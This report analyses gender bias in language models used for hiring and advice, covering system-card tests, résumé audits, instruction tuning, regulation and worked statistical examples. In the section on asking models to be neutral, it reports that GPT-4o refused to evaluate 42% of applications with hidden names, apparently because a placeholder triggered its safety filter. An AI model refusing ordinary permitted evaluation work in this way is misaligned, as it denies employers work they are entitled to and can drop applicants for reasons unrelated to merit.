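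The quality of the answers, including their accuracy, did not depend on the gender or race associated with the name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of all cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate on individual tasks, while every newer model stayed below 1% on every task. Open-ended tasks with long answers had higher rates, and "Write a story" had the highest. In stories, ChatGPT more often gave users with female-sounding names a female main character, which some users might welcome.

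### What one case in a thousand means

A rate of 0.1% means 10,000 stereotyped answers for every 10 million that a service gives. For one person who receives n answers, the chance of at least one affected by a stereotype is

1 − (1 − r)^n

where r is the rate, if the cases are independent.

| Answers received | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

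In practice the cases are not independent, because someone who often asks for stories will see more stereotypes than someone who asks for spelling corrections. Users are unlikely to notice the difference, since each sees only one of the two answers. The rate also gives equal weight to a slightly patronizing tone and worse career advice, so it measures how common the problem is but not how much harm it does.

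These figures measure only how answers change with a user's name, though the user's writing style or stated interests could also affect the answers. The study used mostly English conversations and common American names.

### Bias tests in system cards

OpenAI announced in 2024 that the name test had become part of its standard evaluations. The test still appears in the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which are documents describing each new model's tests and risks.

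The 2024 study estimated a rate across real requests, but the test described in the GPT-5.6 card uses a fixed set of more than 600 prompts that had produced unusually high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The simulated user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o still grades the answers. OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by 10. A 1% difference in biased answers between women's and men's names would be reported as 0.1%. The card gives the scores only in a chart.

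Hard prompts make a rare problem easier to measure, but these prompts were hard for one particular model. Suppose two models each give stereotyped answers to 10 of 1,000 ordinary prompts, with no overlap between the two sets of 10. The second model would get a perfect score on a test built from the first model's failures, although the two are equally biased in ordinary use. The divisor of 10 may also be wrong for a model whose mistakes follow a different pattern. A low score for GPT-5.6 is therefore good evidence that it avoids GPT-4o mini's known failures, but weaker evidence that its overall rate of stereotyped answers is low.

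Anthropic has put more emphasis on politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the lens through which the company trains Claude and evaluates it for bias. One of Anthropic's later system cards lists three tests under bias and integrity:

- political even-handedness;
- election integrity;
- the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about gender and other traits when a question lacks the necessary information.

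The list does not include the 70 decisions from 2023. A model could do well on all three tests and still prefer one of two otherwise identical loan applicants, just as GPT-4 usually declined to guess in ambiguous questions but showed strong associations in word tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described their behaviour on bias and integrity as similar to that of earlier models.

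### Differences between settings

A developer's score for a model may not hold for a product built on it, because the product can use different instructions or settings. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested this with 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They turned reasoning on and off in some models and stored one model at two levels of numerical precision.

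The models assessed patients in pain whose descriptions differed only in race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. The researchers compared each patient with a white man who had the same case, using the same random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. None of the 1,386 comparisons across the configurations remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Pain severity ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

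The result for treatment is less reassuring because the margins of error in the first part of the study, which covered four models and six cases, were wide enough to allow a difference of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. The choice of model and settings clearly mattered more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the white male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

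Young and Matthews also cite an experiment in which six models used for clinical decisions changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their actions when researchers repeated the same prompt. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions. A 10% change after a swap would be strong evidence of a gender effect in a model that changes 2.5% of its answers on repeats, but no evidence in one that changes 23.7%.

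### Selection rates in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which Gerszberg and colleagues cite as a reason to study bias in hiring models, applies to the tools employers actually use. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects, and then

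impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. As a rule of thumb, US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the following example uses 0.8 as the passing mark.

Two hypothetical programs each screen 100 women and 100 men. The first takes 5 points away from any application with a woman's name, then selects everyone who still has at least 70. The women are better qualified, and 60 of them would reach 70 points without the penalty, compared with 40 of the men. The penalty pushes 20 women below the cutoff, so the program selects 40 women and 40 men. The second program does not use names. It selects anyone with five years of unbroken employment, which 30 of the women and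 50 of the men have.

| | Penalty for women's names | Rule about unbroken employment |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Men selected | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Women's results that change under a man's name | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Selection-rate audit | passes | fails |
| Substitution test | fails | passes |

An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss the penalty, because the women's better qualifications cancel it out. Swapping names alone would not reveal the effect of the employment rule, which may exclude many women who took time off to raise children. Whether that rule is unfair depends on whether the job really needs five unbroken years of employment, which neither method can determine.

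Selection rates can also reveal problems that a careful name test excludes by design, such as lower scores for names that a tokenizer splits. But calculating them requires knowing the gender of real applicants, and the rates change whenever a different group of people applies. A single ratio can hide gaps that favor men in some occupations and women in others.

### Data rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also regulates training data. Its Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. Developers who train such systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This applies especially when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when recruiters'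 past selections become new training examples. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom employers will use the system.

Article 10 sets no numerical limit on bias and does not require a name-swap test. Representative data can't guarantee equal treatment by the finished system, as the experiments with balanced images showed.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for hiring software and similar systems. Which date applies to a developer depends on whether EU lawmakers adopted the delay.

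## Résumé audits and their conflicting results, 2024 to 2026

A résumé audit compares how identical applications fare under different names or stated genders. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers similarly in 2001 and 2002, and since 2024 researchers have audited language models that rank, score or choose job applicants. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies automate some part of hiring, though not necessarily with a language model. Some audits found that models favour men, others that they favour women, and one found no reliable difference.

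### Audits with opposite results

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found a preference for men when they tested three retrieval models, which turn documents into vectors so that a program can search for similar ones. In hiring, the program ranks résumés by how similar their vectors are to the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan put women's and men's names on more than 500 publicly available résumés and matched them with job descriptions in nine occupations. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that the discrimination was worst for Black men.

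Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) also found that most models favoured men, especially for better-paid work. For each of 332,044 Indian job advertisements, they asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified woman or man should get an interview, without using résumés. The models chose women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-dominated ones.

Other audits found that models favoured women. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five leading models score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men were at a disadvantage, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, first released in 2025, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 professions, one with a woman's name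 and one with a man's. Nearly all the models chose the woman more often.

Most of this research used English and American-style résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial positions. They converted 60 real résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, into the standard Japanese format. They paired each résumé with 12 women's and 12 men's first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored each applicant from 1 to 10 for a high-status job and a low-status one, such as doctor and nurse.

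Women's names scored 0.162 points higher than men's on average, with a 95% interval of 0.121 to 0.203. If every difference were a single point, the woman would have scored higher in about 16 more pairs per 100 than the man. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and not statistically significant in Llama 3.3.

| Audit | What the model receives | What it does | Favoured overall |
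|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Job description and many résumés | Ranks by similarity | Men |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Job advertisement, no résumé | Chooses a woman or a man | Men, in most models |
| An, Huang and colleagues | One résumé | Scores from 0 to 100 | Women |
| Rozado | Job description and two résumés | Chooses one applicant | Women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | One Japanese résumé | Scores from 1 to 10 | Women |

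Wilson and Caliskan's result may differ from the last three because they tested retrieval models, which measure similarity between documents. Developers train chat models, but not retrieval models, to hold a conversation and avoid prejudiced answers. Wilson and Caliskan also found that name frequency and résumé length affected the ranking, so part of the apparent gender gap may come from how common the names were.

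Model type can't explain the result from India, because the models there also answered questions. A more likely reason is that the models were given no résumés. With two equally qualified applicants and no other details, a model has little to go on except which gender it associates with the job, so the question resembles a word association test more than a hiring decision.

The wording of the job advertisement may matter too. Hoffstedde and colleagues describe a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements for male-dominated jobs emphasized leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT reproduced this framing when it evaluated applicants.

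### Choosing between applicants or scoring them alone

The models Rozado tested behaved differently when they scored each résumé separately, giving women average scores that were only negligibly higher. The task can matter because a choice between two applicants doesn't allow a tie. Suppose a model would rate a woman's application 8.03 and an identical one from a man 8.00. If it must score in whole numbers, both get 8 and the audit finds no gap, but if it must choose one applicant, it may pick the woman every time.

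Both results are useful to an employer, but for different purposes. An employer who interviews everyone with a score of at least 8 would treat these two applicants alike, while one with a single vacancy would have to choose between them.

Whether a model is asked to score candidates or choose between them probably affects the size of the gender gap more than its direction. Two studies, one by An, Huang and colleagues and one by Hoffstedde and colleagues, asked for scores and still found that models favoured women, while Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi asked for a choice and found that most models favoured men.

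### The order of the applicants

Most of Rozado's models also had a substantial tendency to choose the applicant listed first. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* likewise found that the order of the candidates affected models' selections. This effect can create a false gender gap if an audit always lists one gender first, and it can make a real gap look slightly smaller even when the order is balanced.

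For example, suppose that being a woman adds 0.3 to an applicant's log-odds of selection and coming first adds 1.0. For two equally qualified applicants, the results would be as follows.

| Arrangement | Woman chosen |
|---|---|
| Woman always first | 79% |
| Man always first | 33% |
| Each order half the time | 56% |
| Either order, if position had no effect | 57% |

Rozado avoided the false gap by presenting each pair twice with the names swapped. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and gave each label to women and men equally often, the models chose women and men at equal rates. Putting preferred pronouns beside an applicant's name slightly raised their chances. Pronouns are unrelated to ability, so this is further evidence that the choices depended on irrelevant details.

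Applicant order does not seem to be a problem in every audit. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) randomized the order and found no significant overall preference for either position across 20 instruction-tuned models. Some models could still choose the first applicant more often and others the second, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

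### A replication with no significant gap

Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication, meaning they published their plan before collecting results. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The correction is important because 36 separate tests will often produce a false alarm. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be

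1 − 0.95^36 = 84%

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014. This makes false alarms rare but also makes small real differences harder to detect. The replication is therefore a good reason to doubt large gaps that hold in every setting, but it doesn't rule out small ones like those in the largest audits. Planned comparisons that combine occupations also can't reveal a gap that changes direction from one occupation to another.

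### Instruction tuning

Researchers who find a preference for women often attribute it to instruction tuning. According to this explanation, training text favours men, and developers overcorrect when they train models to follow human preferences. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing base models with their tuned versions.

The researchers built 100 applicant profiles for each of 177 US occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. They used official data to set realistic levels of education, experience and skill. Each profile became eight résumés, one for each combination of woman or man, Black or white, and disabled or not. A short block of personal information stated these traits explicitly. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two résumés with different qualifications.

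All 20 tuned models favoured women, selecting them 13% more often on average than otherwise identical men. If two such applicants competed for one place, the woman would win about 53 times in 100. Being a woman helped an applicant about as much as one more year of education. The models also selected Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

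For the ten tuned models with a matching base model, tuning raised the advantage for women from 0.026 to 0.126 in log-odds, an increase of 396%. Wang and colleagues describe this as amplifying the role of gender. But the base models hardly responded to anything on the résumés, and tuning also greatly increased the effect of qualifications.

| Difference between the applicants | Log-odds, base | Log-odds, tuned | Tuned ÷ base |
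|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Higher skills, by one standard deviation | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Higher grades, by one standard deviation | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Has the relevant technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Gender had the same effect as 1.2 years of education in the base models and 1.3 years in the tuned ones. Most of the fivefold increase is therefore expected when a model that answers almost at random learns to do the task. Tuning increased the effect of gender somewhat more than that of any qualification, so it plausibly also added some bias in favour of women, but much less than the full 396% increase.

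In the tuned models, the same qualifications also had different effects for women and men. A higher skill level helped women more than men, but women's advantage fell from 15% to 10% when résumés showed no work experience. Wang and colleagues compare this to statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on beliefs about the person's group.

Instruction tuning does not always produce a preference for women, as the results from India show. A model's size does not determine which gender it favors either. Wang and colleagues found that tuned models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters favored the same gender.

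### *Automating inequality?*

None of these audits looked at who wrote the résumé. Many applicants now use a chatbot to write one, and an employer may then use another to judge it. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, studied both steps together.

The project began two years earlier at Bocconi University in Milan. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered a plan to tell models that a job seeker was a woman, a man, or neither, and to test how they wrote and screened résumés. In December, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented early results under the same title. They reported that models discriminated against women, and more so when the same kind of model both wrote and screened the applications.

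The 2026 paper used six newer models. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists them as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. Each model wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 US occupations, for a total of 35,280. The researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random and kept the rest of the request the same.

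The résumés that the models wrote for women mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion, more often than those they wrote for men. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell from the remaining words whether a résumé was written for a woman or a man 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between equal groups.

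The next step was to have models score the applicants. The results depended on the occupation:

- Where women held less than 10% of the jobs, they scored about 2.7% lower than men.
- Where women held more than 80% of the jobs, they had an advantage of about the same size.
- Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

In a simulated first round of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. A small difference in scores can have this effect because many applicants score close to the cutoff.

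The models also recommended salaries. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, they recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. A woman who trusts such a recommendation may ask for less in an interview without knowing that a man would have received different advice.

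Age may add to these effects. Guilbeault and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave women younger ages and less experience when it wrote résumés. Stanford (2025) reports that ChatGPT also rated older men higher, even when the starting information was the same.

### Separating writing from screening

A gap in the final score can come from the words in the résumé, from the gender that the screening model sees, or from both. To separate them, a researcher can show the same résumé under both genders. Write S(W, woman) for the average score of a résumé that a model wrote for a woman and that the screening model believes to be a woman's, with M for one written for a man. The total gap is then

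S(W, woman) − S(M, man) = [S(W, woman) − S(W, man)] + [S(W, man) − S(M, man)]

The first pair of brackets measures the screening effect, because only the stated gender changes, and the second measures the writing effect, because only the résumé changes. The following scores are invented but produce a total gap of 2.7%.

| | Presented as a woman's | Presented as a man's |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a woman | 72.0 | 73.2 |
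| Résumé written for a man | 72.7 | 74.0 |

The woman with a résumé written for a woman scores 72.0, and the man with one written for a man scores 74.0. Of this 2.0-point gap, 1.2 points come from screening and 0.8 from writing. Hiding her gender during screening would remove only the 1.2 points from screening.

The PNAS researchers found that models scored the same document differently depending on the applicant's gender, and that wording the models had chosen also affected the scores. When applicants supplied detailed information about their education and experience, the résumés that models wrote differed less by gender, but the bias in screening remained. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) suggests that the résumés differed less because concrete information gives the model less room to invent a generic profile.

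### How opposite gaps cancel

The models in the PNAS study could still have treated women and men unequally in most jobs despite the near-zero average, because leads in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose there are equal numbers of female and male test applicants among both mechanics and nurses. If men have a 2-point lead among mechanics and women have a 2-point lead among nurses, the two leads average to zero, even if the favoured group in each occupation is 4.8 points more likely to pass the first screen.

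| | Mechanics | Nurses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average score | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Men's average score | 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Women who pass | 45.2% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Men who pass | 50.0% | 45.2% | 47.6% |

An audit that reported only the last column would find no difference, although the model disadvantages one gender in each occupation. In general,

average gap = Σ (share of test applications in the occupation × gap in the occupation)

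Two teams could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different mixes of occupations. With three occupations like mechanics for every one like nurses, the average gap would be (3 × −2 + 1 × 2) / 4 = −1, a disadvantage for women. The reverse mix would give women an advantage of the same size.

A selection-rate audit of real applicants, like those New York City requires, can miss the problem because women and men mostly apply where the model favours them. Suppose each occupation has 1,000 applicants, and women are 5% of the applicants for mechanic jobs and 90% of those for nursing jobs. With the same pass rates, 49.7% of all the women and 49.5% of all the men get through. These combined rates look fair, but the screening makes both occupations more segregated than their applicant pools. Women's share falls from 5% of the mechanic applicants to 4.5%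 of those who pass, and men's share falls from 10% of the nursing applicants to 9.1% of those who pass.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, comments on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) and recommends auditing each occupation separately for this reason. But each occupation has fewer applicants, so chance differences are larger. Averaging the gaps' absolute sizes would not solve this, because random errors would no longer cancel and even a neutral model would appear biased.

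### Whether occupations explain the conflict

Carrasco Farré also thinks opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They probably explain some of the disagreement, but two of the audits found no reversal. In Japan, models favoured women's names for all four types of job, slightly more strongly in finance than in healthcare. Wang and colleagues found an average preference for women across 177 occupations, far more than most audits cover, so an unusual choice of jobs can't easily explain the result.

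Their results do show a weaker version of the occupational pattern. The researchers ranked occupations by the share of workers who are women and estimated how women's advantage changed with that rank. The table applies their estimates to an occupation with average pay and employment.

| Models | Occupation with the smallest share of women | Middle of the ranking | Occupation with the largest share of women |
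|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.1% | +2.5% | +5.3% |
| Tuned | +10.6% | +12.7% | +14.9% |

The base models had almost no preference in the most male occupations and favoured women in the most female ones. The tuned models favoured women across the whole range. Women's advantage in the tuned models still appears to rise with their share of the occupation, but this rise was not statistically significant, nor was it significantly different from the rise in the base models.

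These figures suggest that the audits differ in two separate ways. The first is the overall preference for women or men, which may depend on how the models were tuned and how the question was asked. The second is how closely the preference follows the gender balance of the occupation. An overall preference near zero with a clear occupational pattern would produce the PNAS result. A strong overall preference for women would leave them ahead even among mechanics, as Wang and colleagues found. An overall preference for men with a similar occupational pattern would resemble the results from India.

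This account fits most of the results but does not explain why the general level differs so much between audits of tuned models. The PNAS researchers used several models newer than those Wang and colleagues used, asked for scores instead of choices, and had models write the résumés. Wang and colleagues stated every applicant's race and disability status along with their gender, which may have led the models to associate the task with discrimination. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

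The studies also conflict on pay. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a stronger preference for men in better-paid jobs. Wang and colleagues found that women's advantage grew with the hourly wage, but only after tuning. Neither the balance of women and men nor a shift in the general level of preference explains these opposite results.

### Asking models to be neutral

An employer who buys access to a model usually can't retrain it but can change the prompt. In 2023, a legal warning in the prompt removed most of the differences in Claude 2's decisions. Instructions were less effective in the newer hiring audits.

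Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender and judge only skills, experience and achievements. The effect size, the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, fell from 0.383 to 0.287 in GPT-4o, from 0.310 to 0.242 in Gemini and from 0.153 to 0.081 in DeepSeek. In Llama it rose from 0.072 to 0.125 and became significant. The team concludes that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce the effect overall.

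In the PNAS study, simply asking the models to be gender-neutral also had almost no effect. Asking them to favour women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20% in every kind of occupation, over seven times the original gap of 2.7%. In the mechanics example, a 20% increase would lift the women's average from 72 to 86, far above the men's 74.

Hiding the applicant's name seems more reliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a program to replace each name with a neutral placeholder, and nearly all of the preference for women disappeared. But their design made this almost certain, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, and without it the models received the same text twice. The result confirms that the program replaced every name, but it doesn't show that removing names is enough for ordinary résumés. Those may also mention a women's football team or a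 gap for childcare, or contain the kind of wording that let the PNAS classifier identify gender 81% of the time.

GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications with hidden names, apparently because the placeholder used in place of the name triggered its safety filter. An employer who removed names without checking for refusals could lose many applicants for a reason unrelated to gender or merit.

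The Manhattan Institute also concludes that hiding demographic information can help, but recommends that employers keep monitoring each group's outcomes. Monitoring would catch indirect signals that the masking missed, provided the employer looks at each occupation separately.

Another test in the PNAS study signalled gender by name instead of stating it. Five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for stated gender will hold for names, even with the same model.

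### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared their models with field experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers. Their main source of data on human decisions was a review of 169 such experiments from 2005 to 2020. The figures measure how much more or less often a group received a positive response than equally qualified applicants outside it.

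| Group | Human employers | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +4% | +13% |
| Black applicants | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled applicants | −41% | −6% |

The models therefore appear to reverse the racial bias of human employers, greatly reduce the bias against disabled people, and triple a small preference for women. The reversal for race is the safest of these conclusions because it does not depend on the exact sizes of the effects.

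The comparison for gender is less secure because the two figures measure different kinds of decision. An employer in a field experiment can contact both applicants or neither. The models had to choose exactly one. The callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan recorded for white-sounding and African-American-sounding names show how much this matters. Their results support three different estimates of the same employers' bias:

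- The ratio of callback rates is 9.65 / 6.45 = 1.50, a 50% advantage for white-sounding names.
- Among employers who treated the two groups differently, the ratio is 8.4 / 3.5 = 2.4, a 140% advantage.
- If the 88% who treated them equally had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin, the ratio would be (44 + 8.4) / (44 + 3.5) = 1.10, a 10% advantage.

A forced choice could therefore make a human preference look larger or smaller than callbacks do, depending on how employers would break ties. Unless we know how they would, it is unclear whether the models' 13% is really three times the employers' 4%.

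Field experiments usually signal gender through a name, while these models were given the applicant's gender explicitly. Stated gender affected Claude 2 more than names did, so stating it may have enlarged the models' preference. The field experiments also came from several countries, while the models judged applicants for US occupations.

The models look less biased on pay than the labour market. Carrasco Farré notes that the average difference of 1.6% in recommended salaries is far below the actual pay gap. But the women and men had comparable qualifications, so the lower recommendations are still unequal treatment.

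A model's bias could affect more people than an employer's, even if it is no larger. Human discrimination in hiring is concentrated among a minority of employers, whereas every tuned model that Wang and colleagues tested favoured women. If many employers used similar models, an applicant rejected by one would be less likely to be accepted by another. At the PNAS study's difference of 4.8 percentage points for the most male-dominated jobs, 4,800 fewer women than men would pass the first screen if 100,000 of each applied. However, the study simulated these decisions and did not measure whether real applicants lost jobs.

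### Imbalance as the cause

The PNAS pattern would be expected if models had learned from text to associate some jobs with women and others with men. Carrasco Farré calls AI a mirror of the labour market. Wang and colleagues' results for base models support this view, since those models had learned only to predict text, and their preference for women rose with women's share of an occupation.

A surplus of men in the training text can't explain the general preference for women. A model that simply reproduced that surplus would favor men, or at least not favor women in male-dominated jobs. Something in tuning better explains most of this preference, even after allowing for the models' greater attention to every part of the résumé.

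Wang and colleagues examined the tuning data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their audit with fully open training data, to find out why tuning benefited women and Black applicants but not disabled ones. Among 110,295 examples intended to make the model safe, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gaps were larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. The researchers think this imbalance helps explain the difference in who benefited.

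The order of the groups only partly fits this explanation. Examples that argued for equality were more common for race than for gender, yet across all the tuned models the advantage was larger for women than for Black applicants. With only three groups, many other differences could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the explanation by adding or removing such examples, retuning Olmo 3 and repeating the audit.

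Models can also develop a preference without any imbalance in their training text. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game that researchers from Princeton University and the University of Chicago gave to language models. The applicants belonged to four invented ethnic groups, including the Tufa and the Aima, and were all equally likely to succeed in any job. After each hire, the player learned whether the new employee had succeeded. People formed stereotypes from this feedback, and the models were even more likely to do so.

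Chance alone can start the process. Suppose every applicant has an 80% chance of success as a doctor, and a player stops hiring doctors from any group whose first doctor fails. The chance that the first doctor fails in at least one of the four groups is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. The player then never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. A hiring program that learned from its own results in this way could come to prefer men or women even if its training text were balanced.
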